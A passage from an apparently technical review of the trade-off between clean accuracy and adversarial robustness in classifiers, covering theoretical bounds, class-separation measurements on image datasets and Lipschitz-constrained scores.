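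Class sizes have a similar effect on bell-shaped classes. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, study two classes with normal distributions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and with variance 1 in every direction. A share $\pi$ of the inputs belongs to the class at $\mu$. With $q=\ln\big((1-\pi)/\pi\big)$, the Bayes classifier is $\mathrm{sign}(x\cdot\mu-q/2)$. For $\ell_2$ attacks of size $\varepsilon<\|\mu\|$, they prove that the classifier

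$$\mathrm{sign}\Big(x\cdot\mu\,\big(1-\varepsilon/\|\mu\|\big)-q/2\Big)$$

has the lowest robust risk. An attack in effect moves each class centre towards the other by $\varepsilon$, and the formula is the Bayes classifier for the closer centres.

If the classes are equally common, $q=0$ and the two classifiers coincide. Otherwise, the robust classifier misclassifies more of the rare class. Dobriban and colleagues plot the case $\|\mu\|=1$, $\pi=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, where the threshold for $x\cdot\mu$ moves from 0.69 to 1.39. This raises the clean error from 11.2% to 13.7% and lowers the robust error from 20.8% to 18.6%. They also prove that for every classifier there is a linear one whose clean and robust risks are both no higher, so using a deeper network would not remove the trade-off. With three classes in a row, the effect can be more drastic. If the middle class has 30% of the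 inputs and the outer two have 35% each, a classifier that never predicts the middle class can be more robust than the Bayes classifier.

Accuracy and robustness can conflict even when the classes are equally common. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, considers equally common, normally distributed classes whose features have different variances. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of each class, the Bayes classifier weights the features by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ and the best robust classifier by $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where $\tau$ grows with the attack budget. With two features of mean 1 and variances 1 and 0.01, the Bayes classifier gives the less variable feature a hundred times the weight of the other, because it is much more reliable on clean inputs. At $\tau=1$, the robust classifier gives it only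 about twice the weight, because an attacker can shift both features equally far.

Kumano proves that, under mild conditions, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy in this setting even with infinite data. Kumano also trained transformers on two-class tasks from Tiny ImageNet, where adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. This is the usual trade-off, which every explanation predicts, so the experiment does not support this explanation over the others.

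### Bahmani's inequality

These results depend on particular distributions. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, gives a bound that holds for any function and any distribution. It is easiest to derive for the squared loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$. Take an input $X$ with label $Y$ and a perturbation $\Delta$. Since $a^2+b^2\ge\tfrac12(a-b)^2$ for any two numbers,

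$$\tfrac12\big(f(X)-Y\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(f(X+\Delta)-Y\big)^2\;\ge\;\tfrac14\big(f(X+\Delta)-f(X)\big)^2.$$

If the two predictions are far apart, the label cannot be close to both. Now let the attacker choose the worst $\Delta$ for each input, and average over inputs. The first term on the left becomes the clean risk and the second becomes the robust risk, so

$$R(f)+R_\varepsilon(f)\;\ge\;\tfrac14\,L_\varepsilon(f),\qquad L_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb E\sup_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|f(X+\Delta)-f(X)\big|^2.$$

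Bahmani calls $L_\varepsilon(f)$ the *mean local sharpness factor*. The published constant is 1/6 instead of 1/4 because the general proof also covers pairs of predictions with different labels. That proof gives a further lower bound on the sum, $\tfrac16\mathbb E(Y-Y')^2$, where $Y$ and $Y'$ are two independent labels for the same input. Noisy labels therefore also keep the sum high. For classifiers that output probabilities and are trained on the usual logarithmic loss, the same bounds hold if the change in $f$ is measured by the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities.

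Robust risk is never lower than clean risk, so it makes up at least half of the sum. If every nearly optimal predictor has a large $L_\varepsilon$, none can be robust. But having a large $L_\varepsilon$ is different from being discontinuous. A step from 0 to 1 and a continuous ramp much narrower than $\varepsilon$ have almost the same $L_\varepsilon$, and both values are small if few inputs lie nearby.

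Bahmani also gives a version for plain classification errors. The *$\varepsilon$-core* of a decision region is the set of points that stay inside the region under every perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$. If $X$ lies outside every core, the attacker can obtain at least two different labels near $X$, and at least one of them is wrong. Hence

$$R(f)+R_\varepsilon(f)\;\ge\;\mathbb P\big(X\text{ lies outside every }\varepsilon\text{-core}\big).$$

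The robust error alone is in fact at least this large, because the attacker is free to pick the wrong label.

In the one-dimensional example with the threshold at 0.5, the points outside the cores are those between 0.45 and 0.55. They make up 10% of the data, which equals the sum of the two errors whether or not the densities are equal. Yet there is a trade-off only when the densities are unequal. A high sum of risks therefore does not establish a trade-off unless we also know that no single function minimises both risks. Bahmani calls a predictor robust if its robust risk is comparable to the lowest possible *clean* risk, and a predictor can fail that test even when it minimises both risks.

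### Regression, and a condition on the data

Bahmani's worked example is regression with labels $Y=\langle\theta_*,X\rangle^k+Z$, where $Z$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and predictors of the form $\langle\theta,x\rangle^k$. The linear case, $k=1$, shows the main idea. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the attacker can move each input by up to $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. The attacker can then change a prediction by up to $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$, so $L_\varepsilon=\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2$. An accurate predictor needs $\theta$ close to $\theta_*$, so its robust risk is at least of the order of $\varepsilon^2\|\theta_*\|^2$, which is far above the noise variance $\sigma^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $\sigma/\|\theta_*\|$.

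For general $k$, the budget beyond which robustness is impossible, unless the signal is weak, is of the order of

$$\min\left\{\frac{C_k^k}{k}\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\mathrm{SNR}}},\;\;C_k\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\mathrm{SNR}^{1/k}}}\right\}.$$

SNR is the mean square of the signal divided by $\sigma^2$, and $C_k$ limits how heavy the tails of the inputs are. The factor $\lambda$ is the largest possible ratio of the variance of $\langle\theta,X\rangle$ to the squared effect of a unit attack on $\langle\theta,X\rangle$.

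Two of the conclusions Bahmani draws from this formula need correcting. The first is that the tolerable $\ell_\infty$ budget shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ with the number of inputs $d$. This is true when the weights are spread evenly over all inputs, and for $d=3{,}072$, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, the budget is then 55 times smaller than in the $\ell_2$ case. It is not true for a predictor that uses a single input, because changing the other inputs doesn't affect its output. The second concerns the degree $k$. In Bahmani's own calculation for inputs with light tails, the threshold rises with $k$ from $k=2$ onwards at a fixed SNR, so the bound rules out less at higher degrees, whereas the introduction suggests that robustness gets worse as $k$ rises.

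Linear regression does have a real trade-off, and Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculate it exactly for normally distributed inputs. If $c$ is the clean risk of a linear predictor, measured by the squared error without the factor ½, its robust risk is

$$c+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2+2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|\sqrt{c}.$$

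They prove that the best compromises all have the form $\theta=\theta_*/(1+\gamma)$ with $\gamma\ge0$, so making the predictor more robust means shrinking the true weights. For $\|\theta_*\|=\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the true weights have a clean risk of 1.00 and a robust risk of 2.05. Robust risk is lowest, at 1.76, when the weights are about 52% of their true size, but clean risk then rises to 1.23. Both predictors are linear, so once again continuity does not explain the increase in clean risk.

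Bahmani also asks which distributions allow robustness at all. A predictor of widely varying labels must itself vary widely across the data, but a robust one must vary little within $\varepsilon$ of each input. Let $K_\varepsilon$ be the largest value of $\mathrm{Var}(f(X))/L_\varepsilon(f)$ among the functions in the hypothesis class. For the squared loss, $\mathrm{Var}(Y)\le4R(f)+2\,\mathrm{Var}(f(X))$, and combining this with the sharpness bound gives

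$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)\;\le\;4R(f)+12\,K_\varepsilon\,\big(R(f)+R_\varepsilon(f)\big).$$

If the labels vary widely and both risks are close to the lowest clean risk, $K_\varepsilon$ must therefore be large. $K_\varepsilon$ resembles the *Poincaré constant* of a distribution, which is the largest ratio between the variance of a function and its mean squared gradient. For normally distributed inputs with variance 1, the Poincaré constant is 1 and $K_\varepsilon$ is roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ for small budgets, which gives the same threshold as before for linear regression. If the data lie in clumps more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a function can be constant around each clump and still differ between clumps. If the hypothesis class contains such functions, $K_\varepsilon$ is infinite and the condition rules nothing out.

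### Features that an attacker can reverse

The best-known argument for a conflict in the data uses a two-class problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features is weak and normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

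A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of the weak features has mean $\eta y$ and variance $1/d$. With $\eta=3/\sqrt d$, which is 0.03 when $d=10{,}000$, the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta=0.06$ can shift every weak feature from mean $\eta y$ to mean $-\eta y$, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack barely affects the strong feature, whose values are 2 apart.

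Tsipras and colleagues prove that *any* classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against this attack. The reason is that attacked inputs look exactly like clean inputs with the other label. Suppose that the strong feature points one way and the weak features come from the distribution for the opposite label. Among clean inputs, this happens with probability $1-p$, and the weak features are right. Among attacked inputs, it happens with probability $p$, and the strong feature is right. A classifier that sides with the strong feature on some share of these inputs gains $p$ times that share in robust accuracy and loses $1-p$ times that share in clean accuracy. When strong and weak features agree, contradicting both of them is an even worse bargain, as it gains only $1-p$ and loses $p$. Robust accuracy can therefore never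 be more than $p/(1-p)$ times the clean error.

For $p=0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% on both. Tsipras and colleagues also show that the training objective determines which kind of linear classifier is learned. For slightly larger $\eta$, a support vector machine that minimises the ordinary loss has more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while one that minimises the adversarial loss has 95% on both.

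The construction also offers an explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. Every accurate classifier for this problem relies on the same weak features, so shifting those features makes all of them misclassify. Barati and colleagues instead explained transfer by the convergence of holomorphic functions.

Tsipras and colleagues found some of this in real data when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier put weight even on pixels weakly correlated with the label, whereas the robust one ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also gave a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. With larger networks, they found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when training examples were few, but reduced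 it on the full data sets. Javanmard and colleagues derive the same reversal for linear regression. This reversal fits the view that the conflict lies in the data, since a conflict caused only by a shortage of examples should shrink as the training set grows. But the largest of these training sets were still small by current standards, and the experiment on digits covers only linear classifiers.

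It is also unclear whether photographs resemble the construction, because its two classes overlap. Its weak features are normally distributed, so any combination of them can occur with either label. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assumed that no classifier for this task is both robust and very accurate. They point out that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore, so people may not be the robust and very accurate classifiers of photographs that they might seem to be. They add that even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, trained networks may still rely on brittle features and lose accuracy when adversarial training takes those features away. That may well be true, but it is a weaker claim, because it attributes the problem to what networks learn and no longer implies that the best predictor is fragile.

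The results for normal classes are open to the same objection. Dobriban and colleagues note that such classes are not separated, and that cutting off their tails to separate them would lead to a large test error. Robustness and accuracy can conflict even when the classes do not overlap. In the one-dimensional example, the input determines the label completely, and the trade-off arises because the classes touch at 0.5. If no inputs lay between 0.45 and 0.55, the threshold at 0.5 would make no clean or robust errors, whatever the densities elsewhere. The view therefore holds only if a fair share of inputs lie close enough to the other class for a perturbation to reach it, so the evidence of Yang and colleagues that image classes are well separated counts against it.

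### How far the boundary can move

Even where the Bayes classifier differs from a classifier that minimises the robust risk, the difference may be small. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the region $A_0$ that the Bayes classifier assigns to one of two classes with the region $A_\varepsilon$ that a minimiser of the robust risk assigns to it. The shape of $A_\varepsilon$ is unrestricted. The paper measures the difference within a bounded part of the input space by the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other region.

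They assume that both classes have continuous densities and that the difference between these densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. The distance between the regions is then at most

- $C\sqrt\varepsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is locally Lipschitz, which allows corners, and
- $C\varepsilon$ if the boundary is also smooth, in a sense that depends on the norm of the attack.

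The two rates come from a trade-off between clean errors and the length of the boundary. An attacker can push inputs near the boundary across it, so for small budgets $\varepsilon$ the robust risk is roughly the clean risk plus $\varepsilon$ times a measure of the boundary's length. In two dimensions, rounding off a corner at scale $r$ shortens the boundary by about $r$, which reduces the second term by about $\varepsilon r$. It also mislabels an area of about $r^2$, where the densities differ by about $r$, and so adds about $r^3$ to the clean risk. The two effects balance when $r$ is about $\sqrt\varepsilon$. If the boundary is a circle, moving it inwards by $r$ also reduces the second term by about $\varepsilon r$ but adds about $r^2$ to the clean risk, so the effects balance when $r$ is about $\varepsilon$. Morris and colleagues use these two cases to argue that neither rate can be improved.

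A small shift in the boundary raises the clean risk by even less. If the boundary moves by $s$, the mislabelled strip has width $s$, and the class densities within it differ by at most the order of $s$, so the excess clean risk is at most of the order of $s^2$. This bound is of order $\varepsilon$ for a boundary with corners and $\varepsilon^2$ for a smooth one. The one-dimensional example lies outside the theorem because its class densities jump at 0.5. In that example, the boundary moved by $\varepsilon$ and the clean error rose by $0.4\varepsilon$, which is much more than $\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small.

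Morris and colleagues contrast their result with Nakkiran's, which attributes the trade-off to classifiers that are too simple. They likewise read the construction of Tsipras and colleagues as a result about linear classifiers, but its bound holds for every classifier. Their theorem is still compatible with that bound, because the theorem concerns a fixed distribution as the budget shrinks, whereas the attack on the weak features needs a budget of at least $2\eta$.

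For images, the theorem gives little numerical reassurance. It improves greatly on an earlier bound by Morris and Murray, which was of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$. For CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, that expression is 0.999, nearly the full range of a pixel value, while $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 0.18. But the constants are unknown and can grow with the number of inputs. In the smooth case, $C$ is proportional to $d$ when the other properties of the data stay fixed, and $d\varepsilon$ is 96 for CIFAR-10. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, but it requires at least about $\varepsilon^{-3d/2}$ examples, which is more than $10^{6900}$ for CIFAR-10.

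### When both optimal rates are out of reach

With finite data there is another source of conflict, because a learner also has to decide which details of the boundary are worth keeping. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, work out when the best possible clean performance rules out the best possible robust performance. Write $\mathcal E_0(f)$ for the amount by which the clean error of $f$ exceeds that of the Bayes classifier, and $\mathcal E_r(f)$ for the amount by which its robust error, under $\ell_2$ attacks of size $r$, exceeds the same clean benchmark. Let $B_r(f)$ be the probability that an attack can change the predicted label, which is the share of inputs outside Bahmani's cores. They prove that

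$$\tfrac12\big(\mathcal E_0(f)+B_r(f)\big)\;\le\;\mathcal E_r(f)\;\le\;\mathcal E_0(f)+B_r(f).$$

Unlike Bahmani's inequality, which bounds the risks only from below, this inequality also bounds the robust risk from above. A classifier with low clean risk and few exposed inputs must therefore be robust.

Let $g(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ has label 1, so the Bayes boundary is where $g$ crosses ½. Suppose that $g$ can change by at most the order of $h^\beta$ over a distance $h$, with $\beta\le1$, and consider a small interval of width $h$ in which $g$ dips from just above ½ to just below it. A classifier can ignore the dip and give the whole interval one label, which adds about $h^{\beta+1}$ to the clean risk. If it follows the dip instead, perturbations of size $r$ can change its label on a fraction of about $r$ of the inputs. Ignoring every dip narrower than about $r^{1/(\beta+1)}$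 therefore lowers the robust risk, but the clean risk is lower if the classifier follows every dip that can be detected from the data. The two aims conflict when dips narrower than this threshold can be detected.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into *minimax* rates, which describe the lowest risk that a learning method can guarantee for every distribution in a given class. Besides $\beta$, the rates depend on a margin exponent $\alpha$. The share of inputs for which $g$ is within $t$ of ½ is at most of the order of $t^\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ means fewer ambiguous inputs. If $\alpha\beta<1$ and $g$ is equally smooth in all $d$ directions, the best rate for the robust excess risk is

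$$n^{-\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{2\beta+d}}+r^{\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{\beta+1}}.$$

The first term is the usual error from learning from only $n$ examples, and is also the best rate for the clean excess risk. The second remains even if the distribution is known. If $r$ shrinks as $n$ grows but stays much larger than $n^{-(\beta+1)/(2\beta+d)}$, no method can achieve both best rates across the whole class of distributions.

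For example, take $d=1$, $\beta=1$, $\alpha=1/2$ and $r=n^{-1/2}$. The best robust rate is $n^{-3/8}$, but a method that also achieves the best clean rate, $n^{-1/2}$, can guarantee a robust rate of only $n^{-1/3}$. Both robust rates tend to zero, and their ratio is $n^{1/24}$, which is only 2.1 for fifty million examples. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, Zhang and colleagues allowed the clean excess risk to rise step by step. The lowest robust excess risk hardly changed at first, then fell, then levelled off, as their theory predicts.

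The range of budgets for which the theorem proves a conflict almost vanishes in high dimensions. With $\beta=1$ and fifty million CIFAR-10 pictures, the lower limit of that range, $n^{-(\beta+1)/(2\beta+d)}$, is 0.99, well above the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. At that budget, the error from finite data is the larger term in the bound. The theorem also assumes that inputs occur throughout the cube of possible pixel values with a density bounded away from zero. Photographs fill only a tiny part of that cube, and whether a conflict arises for them depends on how many lie close to a photograph of another class.

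## The view that continuity costs nothing when classes are separated

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest distances between pictures of different classes in four data sets and found that the usual attacks change a picture too little to turn it into one from another class. They also proved that when classes are this far apart, a continuous score with a bounded slope can be both accurate and robust. They therefore blame current training methods for the trade-off.

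### How far apart the classes are

Let $\mathcal X^{(1)},\dots,\mathcal X^{(C)}$ be the sets of inputs that belong to the $C$ classes. The data are *r-separated* if

$$\mathrm{dist}\big(\mathcal X^{(i)},\mathcal X^{(j)}\big)\ge 2r\quad\text{for all }i\ne j,$$

where the distance between two sets is the distance between their closest members. The factor 2 is there because an attacker can move either picture to the midpoint, so perfect robust accuracy requires a separation of more than $2\varepsilon$. Later theory sometimes simply assumes such a separation, as *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) does to guarantee that a robust classifier exists.

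Yang and colleagues measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each training picture to the closest training picture with a different label. They did the same for each test picture, again searching the training set. Their data sets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes. In the last column of the table, $r$ is half the smaller of the two distances.

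| Data set | Attack size $\varepsilon$ | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | $r/\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet rows leave out a few pictures. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 SVHN training pictures because one picture appears twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five, and a clearly mislabelled picture lies very close to another. In Restricted ImageNet, they ignored three pictures that appear twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy pictures. With the duplicates left in, the smallest distance would be zero, but there are too few of them to explain a loss of several percentage points.

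The attack size for Restricted ImageNet is about a third of the 4/255 usually used for ImageNet, but the measured separation between classes would allow attacks of up to about 23/255. Yang and colleagues' experiments use these pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. If they also measured the separation on the shrunken pictures, the separation at full size is probably larger, since shrinking by averaging cannot increase the largest difference between two pictures.

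Later measurements mostly agree. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, pooled the training and test sets of CIFAR-10 and found a smallest distance of 54/255, so $r$ is 27/255. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, removed duplicates and found 0.27 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They found only 0.07 for German traffic signs, and half of that is barely more than 8/255.

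CIFAR-100 is a less clear case. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between its classes as 0.067, or 17/255, just above the 16/255 that a budget of 8/255 requires. But it gives zero for the same data in three other measures of distance, which would mean that identical pictures have different labels. The $\ell_\infty$ distance should then be zero too. None of these measurements covers the full ImageNet, where two classes may be similar breeds of dog.

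### A robust score built from distances

For two classes $\mathcal X^+$ and $\mathcal X^-$, Yang and colleagues use the score

$$f(x)=\frac{d(x,\mathcal X^-)-d(x,\mathcal X^+)}{2r},$$

where $d(x,A)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of $A$. The score is positive where the positive class is nearer and negative where the negative class is nearer.

The proof has two steps. First, moving from $x$ to $x'$ changes the distance to any fixed set by at most $\|x-x'\|$, by the triangle inequality. The difference of two such distances changes by at most $2\|x-x'\|$, so after division by $2r$ the slope of $f$ is at most $1/r$. Second, an input $x$ in the positive class has $d(x,\mathcal X^+)=0$ and $d(x,\mathcal X^-)\ge2r$, so $f(x)\ge1$. A perturbation $\delta$ shorter than $r$ lowers the score by less than 1, which leaves it positive. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the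 negative class, so $\mathrm{sign}(f)$ is correct on every input and under every perturbation shorter than $r$. (Yang and colleagues include perturbations of length exactly $r$, but there the score can be zero, as it is midway between two opposite points $2r$ apart.)

Take the one-dimensional example from the previous section, with labels that switch at 0.5, but suppose that no inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The negative class occupies the interval from 0 to 0.4 and the positive class the interval from 0.6 to 1, so $r=0.1$. The score is

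$$f(x)=\begin{cases}5x-3 & 0\le x\le0.4\\ 10x-5 & 0.4\le x\le0.6\\ 5x-2 & 0.6\le x\le1.\end{cases}$$

The score rises from $-3$ to $-1$ across the negative class, from $-1$ to $1$ across the gap and from $1$ to $3$ across the positive class. Its steepest slope is 10, which is $1/r$. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can move the input 0.4 to 0.45, where the score is $-0.5$ and the label is still right.

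With more than two classes, Yang and colleagues compute $d(x,\mathcal X^{(i)})/r$ for every class and choose the class with the smallest value. The value is 0 for the correct class and at least 2 for the others. A perturbation shorter than $r$ changes each value by less than 1.

Their theorem guarantees only a locally Lipschitz score, but the function in the proof satisfies the slope limit everywhere. It also meets a margin requirement, since its hinge loss is zero on all clean inputs. Dividing the score by $1-\varepsilon/r$ also makes the hinge loss zero under attacks of size $\varepsilon<r$, but raises the slope limit to $1/(r-\varepsilon)$. For CIFAR-10, with $r=27/255$ and $\varepsilon=8/255$, this limit is 13.4. No smaller limit would work, because attacked pictures of opposite classes can come within $2(r-\varepsilon)$ of each other and their scores must still differ by 2. When classes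 are separated, then, continuity does not force a loss of accuracy or robustness, and a slope limit with a margin requirement does so only if the limit is too low for that margin.

### Dividing by the slope

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) similarly argue that limiting the slope of networks does not make them less expressive as classifiers, contrary to a common belief. If a trained network $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L>0$, the rescaled network $f=g/L$ has a slope of at most 1 and gives the same labels for any number of classes. A slope limit of 1 therefore excludes no decision boundary that a network with a finite Lipschitz constant can produce.

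Rescaling also adds no robustness. If a score $f$ has slope at most 1 in some norm, a perturbation must have length at least $|f(x)|$ in that norm to bring the score to zero, so $|f(x)|$ is a *certificate*, a proven radius within which the label cannot change. The rescaled network's certificate is $|g(x)|/L$, which is tiny for an ordinary network with a very large $L$.

The division requires a finite $L$, which some continuous scores, such as $\mathrm{sign}(x)\sqrt{|x|}$, do not have. But the score $x$ gives the same labels with slope 1, so we need a way to build a score with bounded slope from the labels alone.

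### The signed distance function

In their Proposition 1, Béthune and colleagues consider a classifier $c$ with labels $+1$ and $-1$ on a closed and bounded set of inputs. They assume that the inputs with each label form a closed set, meaning a set that contains all its limit points. They show that there is then a function $f$ whose sign equals $c$ on all those inputs, with slope at most 1 everywhere and a gradient of length exactly 1 almost everywhere.

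The proposition's condition on closed sets in effect assumes separated classes, because two closed and bounded sets with no point in common are always a positive distance apart. The proposition does not cover a classifier that labels every point in the cube of possible pixel values and uses both labels, because its two regions meet. The construction still works in that case except on the boundary, where the score is zero. This reduces accuracy only if inputs fall exactly on the boundary with positive probability.

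Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets with labels $+1$ and $-1$, and let $\partial$ be the set of points equally far from both. The *signed distance function* is

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\;\;\,d(x,\partial) & \text{if } x \text{ is at least as close to } A \text{ as to } B\\ -d(x,\partial) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To see that its slope is at most 1, take two points $x$ and $y$. If they lie on the same side of $\partial$, the triangle inequality gives the result as before. If they lie on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses $\partial$ at some point $z$. Then

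$$|f(x)-f(y)|=d(x,\partial)+d(y,\partial)\le\|x-z\|+\|z-y\|=\|x-y\|.$$

On the two intervals, $\partial$ is the single point 0.5 and the signed distance function is $x-0.5$. This function differs in magnitude from Yang and colleagues' score but has the same sign everywhere, because both are positive where the positive class is nearer.

Their Corollary 1 is that if the two classes are a positive distance apart, a network built from layers with limited slope can have an overall slope of at most 1 and make no clean errors. This follows because the signed distance function is at least half that distance from zero on every possible input, and such networks can approximate any function of slope 1 on a bounded set as closely as we like. A close enough approximation of the signed distance function therefore has the right sign on every input.

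The signed distance function also has exact certificates. The value $|f(x)|$ is the distance from $x$ to the boundary, so no shorter perturbation can change the label, and a step of that length against the gradient reaches the boundary. No other score of slope 1 with the same boundary gives a larger certificate at any point. Béthune and colleagues apply this to the Bayes classifier and conclude that its signed distance function is the best certified classifier among the most accurate ones. They add that nobody can construct it, because the Bayes classifier is unknown.

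### From samples to distributions

The theorems concern class supports, all the inputs that could occur in each class, whereas the measurements concern finite collections of pictures. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap but argue that even if the supports come close together, close pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness on them should still be possible.

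To support this for fixed test sets, they trained standard networks with access to the test pictures. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Such networks are continuous, so continuity does not prevent a score from fitting these pictures robustly. The result does not measure how well any network could do on new pictures.

The smallest distance between classes in a sample can fall but not rise as the sample grows. For CIFAR-10, Risse and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.27 among 10,000 pictures, and Yang and colleagues found 0.212 in the full training set. For MNIST, they found 0.88 and 0.737 respectively. The true separation in each dataset could be much smaller than these figures.

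As a control, Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 pictures random labels. The smallest distance between differently labelled pictures fell to 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 between the test and training sets, which they took as a sign that the real classes are unusually well separated. But both figures are still above 16/255, or 0.063, so the theorem also guarantees a continuous score that fits all the randomly labelled pictures and withstands attacks of 8/255. Nobody can predict random labels on new pictures, so data can pass this separation test even when no accurate classifier exists. The average distance from a training picture to the nearest one with a different label was 0.479 with real labels and 0.476 with random ones, which suggests that CIFAR-10 pictures are far apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm largely regardless of class.

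Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, deny that the distributions are separated. They argue that taking a photograph loses information, so some pictures could show either of two classes, and note that human annotators disagreed on over a third of the CIFAR-10 pictures they relabelled. They calculate from estimates of the class densities that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255.

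That ceiling is hard to believe. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer withstands attacks on 74.97% of the pictures at 8/255, four times the budget used for the ceiling. Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the ceiling could still be correct, but only if the attacks missed a great many errors. More likely, the ceiling is too low because of how Zhang and Sun estimate the class densities. They spread each class out over the attack budget and measure how far the results overlap. Well-separated classes would not overlap at so small a budget, but the density estimate replaces each picture with a smooth bump of probability, which can itself make classes overlap in 3,072 dimensions. Annotators do disagree, but this has little effect on the recorded labels, since the best ordinary network predicts 99.5% of them correctly.

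### When only the training pictures are known

Yang and colleagues' score requires the distance to every possible picture of a class. If we use the distance to the nearest training picture instead, we get the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. Park and colleagues measured its accuracy on clean test pictures. On MNIST it was 78.92% with $\ell_\infty$ distances and 96.92% with $\ell_2$ distances. On CIFAR-10 it was 18.23% and 35.46%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

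In the example of the two intervals, suppose the only training examples are a negative one at 0.1 and a positive one at 0.6. The input 0.38 is negative and lies at least 0.22 from every positive input, but the classifier gets it wrong because it is 0.28 from the negative example and only 0.22 from the positive one. A wide gap between classes doesn't help if the training examples within each class are even farther apart. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes a proof that nearest-neighbour methods become robust with enough well-separated examples, but in thousands of dimensions the number needed can be enormous.

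Park and colleagues propose a stricter condition called *alignment*, which requires any two members of a class to be closer together than any two members of different classes. They prove that the nearest-neighbour classifier is perfectly accurate on aligned data. Real pictures are far from aligned. In CIFAR-10, some pictures of the same class are 1.0 apart, the largest possible $\ell_\infty$ distance, while some pictures of different classes are only 0.211 apart. Park and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is intrinsic to the input space after all. This does not follow, because alignment is sufficient for accuracy but not necessary, and another classifier may succeed where nearest-neighbour fails. Ordinary networks, for example, classify the same unaligned pictures with more than 99% accuracy.

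### Larger perturbations

On the CIFAR-10 samples, Yang and colleagues' guarantee holds only for budgets below 27/255, half the smallest distance between classes. Risse and colleagues use the full distance as the threshold at which any classifier must trade accuracy for robustness. Both thresholds are correct, but they apply to different claims.

If the budget $\varepsilon$ is more than half the smallest distance between pictures of different classes but less than the full distance, some pairs of pictures cannot both be robust, so robust accuracy falls below 100%. We can choose the largest group of pictures in which any two with different labels are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, and give everything within $\varepsilon$ of each picture that picture's correct label. Every picture outside the group is more than $\varepsilon$ from all pictures of other classes, so none of these assignments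 mislabels it, and we can label it correctly too. The resulting classifier has the highest possible robust accuracy on the sample and no clean errors. Robustness has to reduce clean accuracy only once $\varepsilon$ reaches the full distance and an attacker can turn one picture into another of a different class. For the CIFAR-10 samples, this happens at 54/255.

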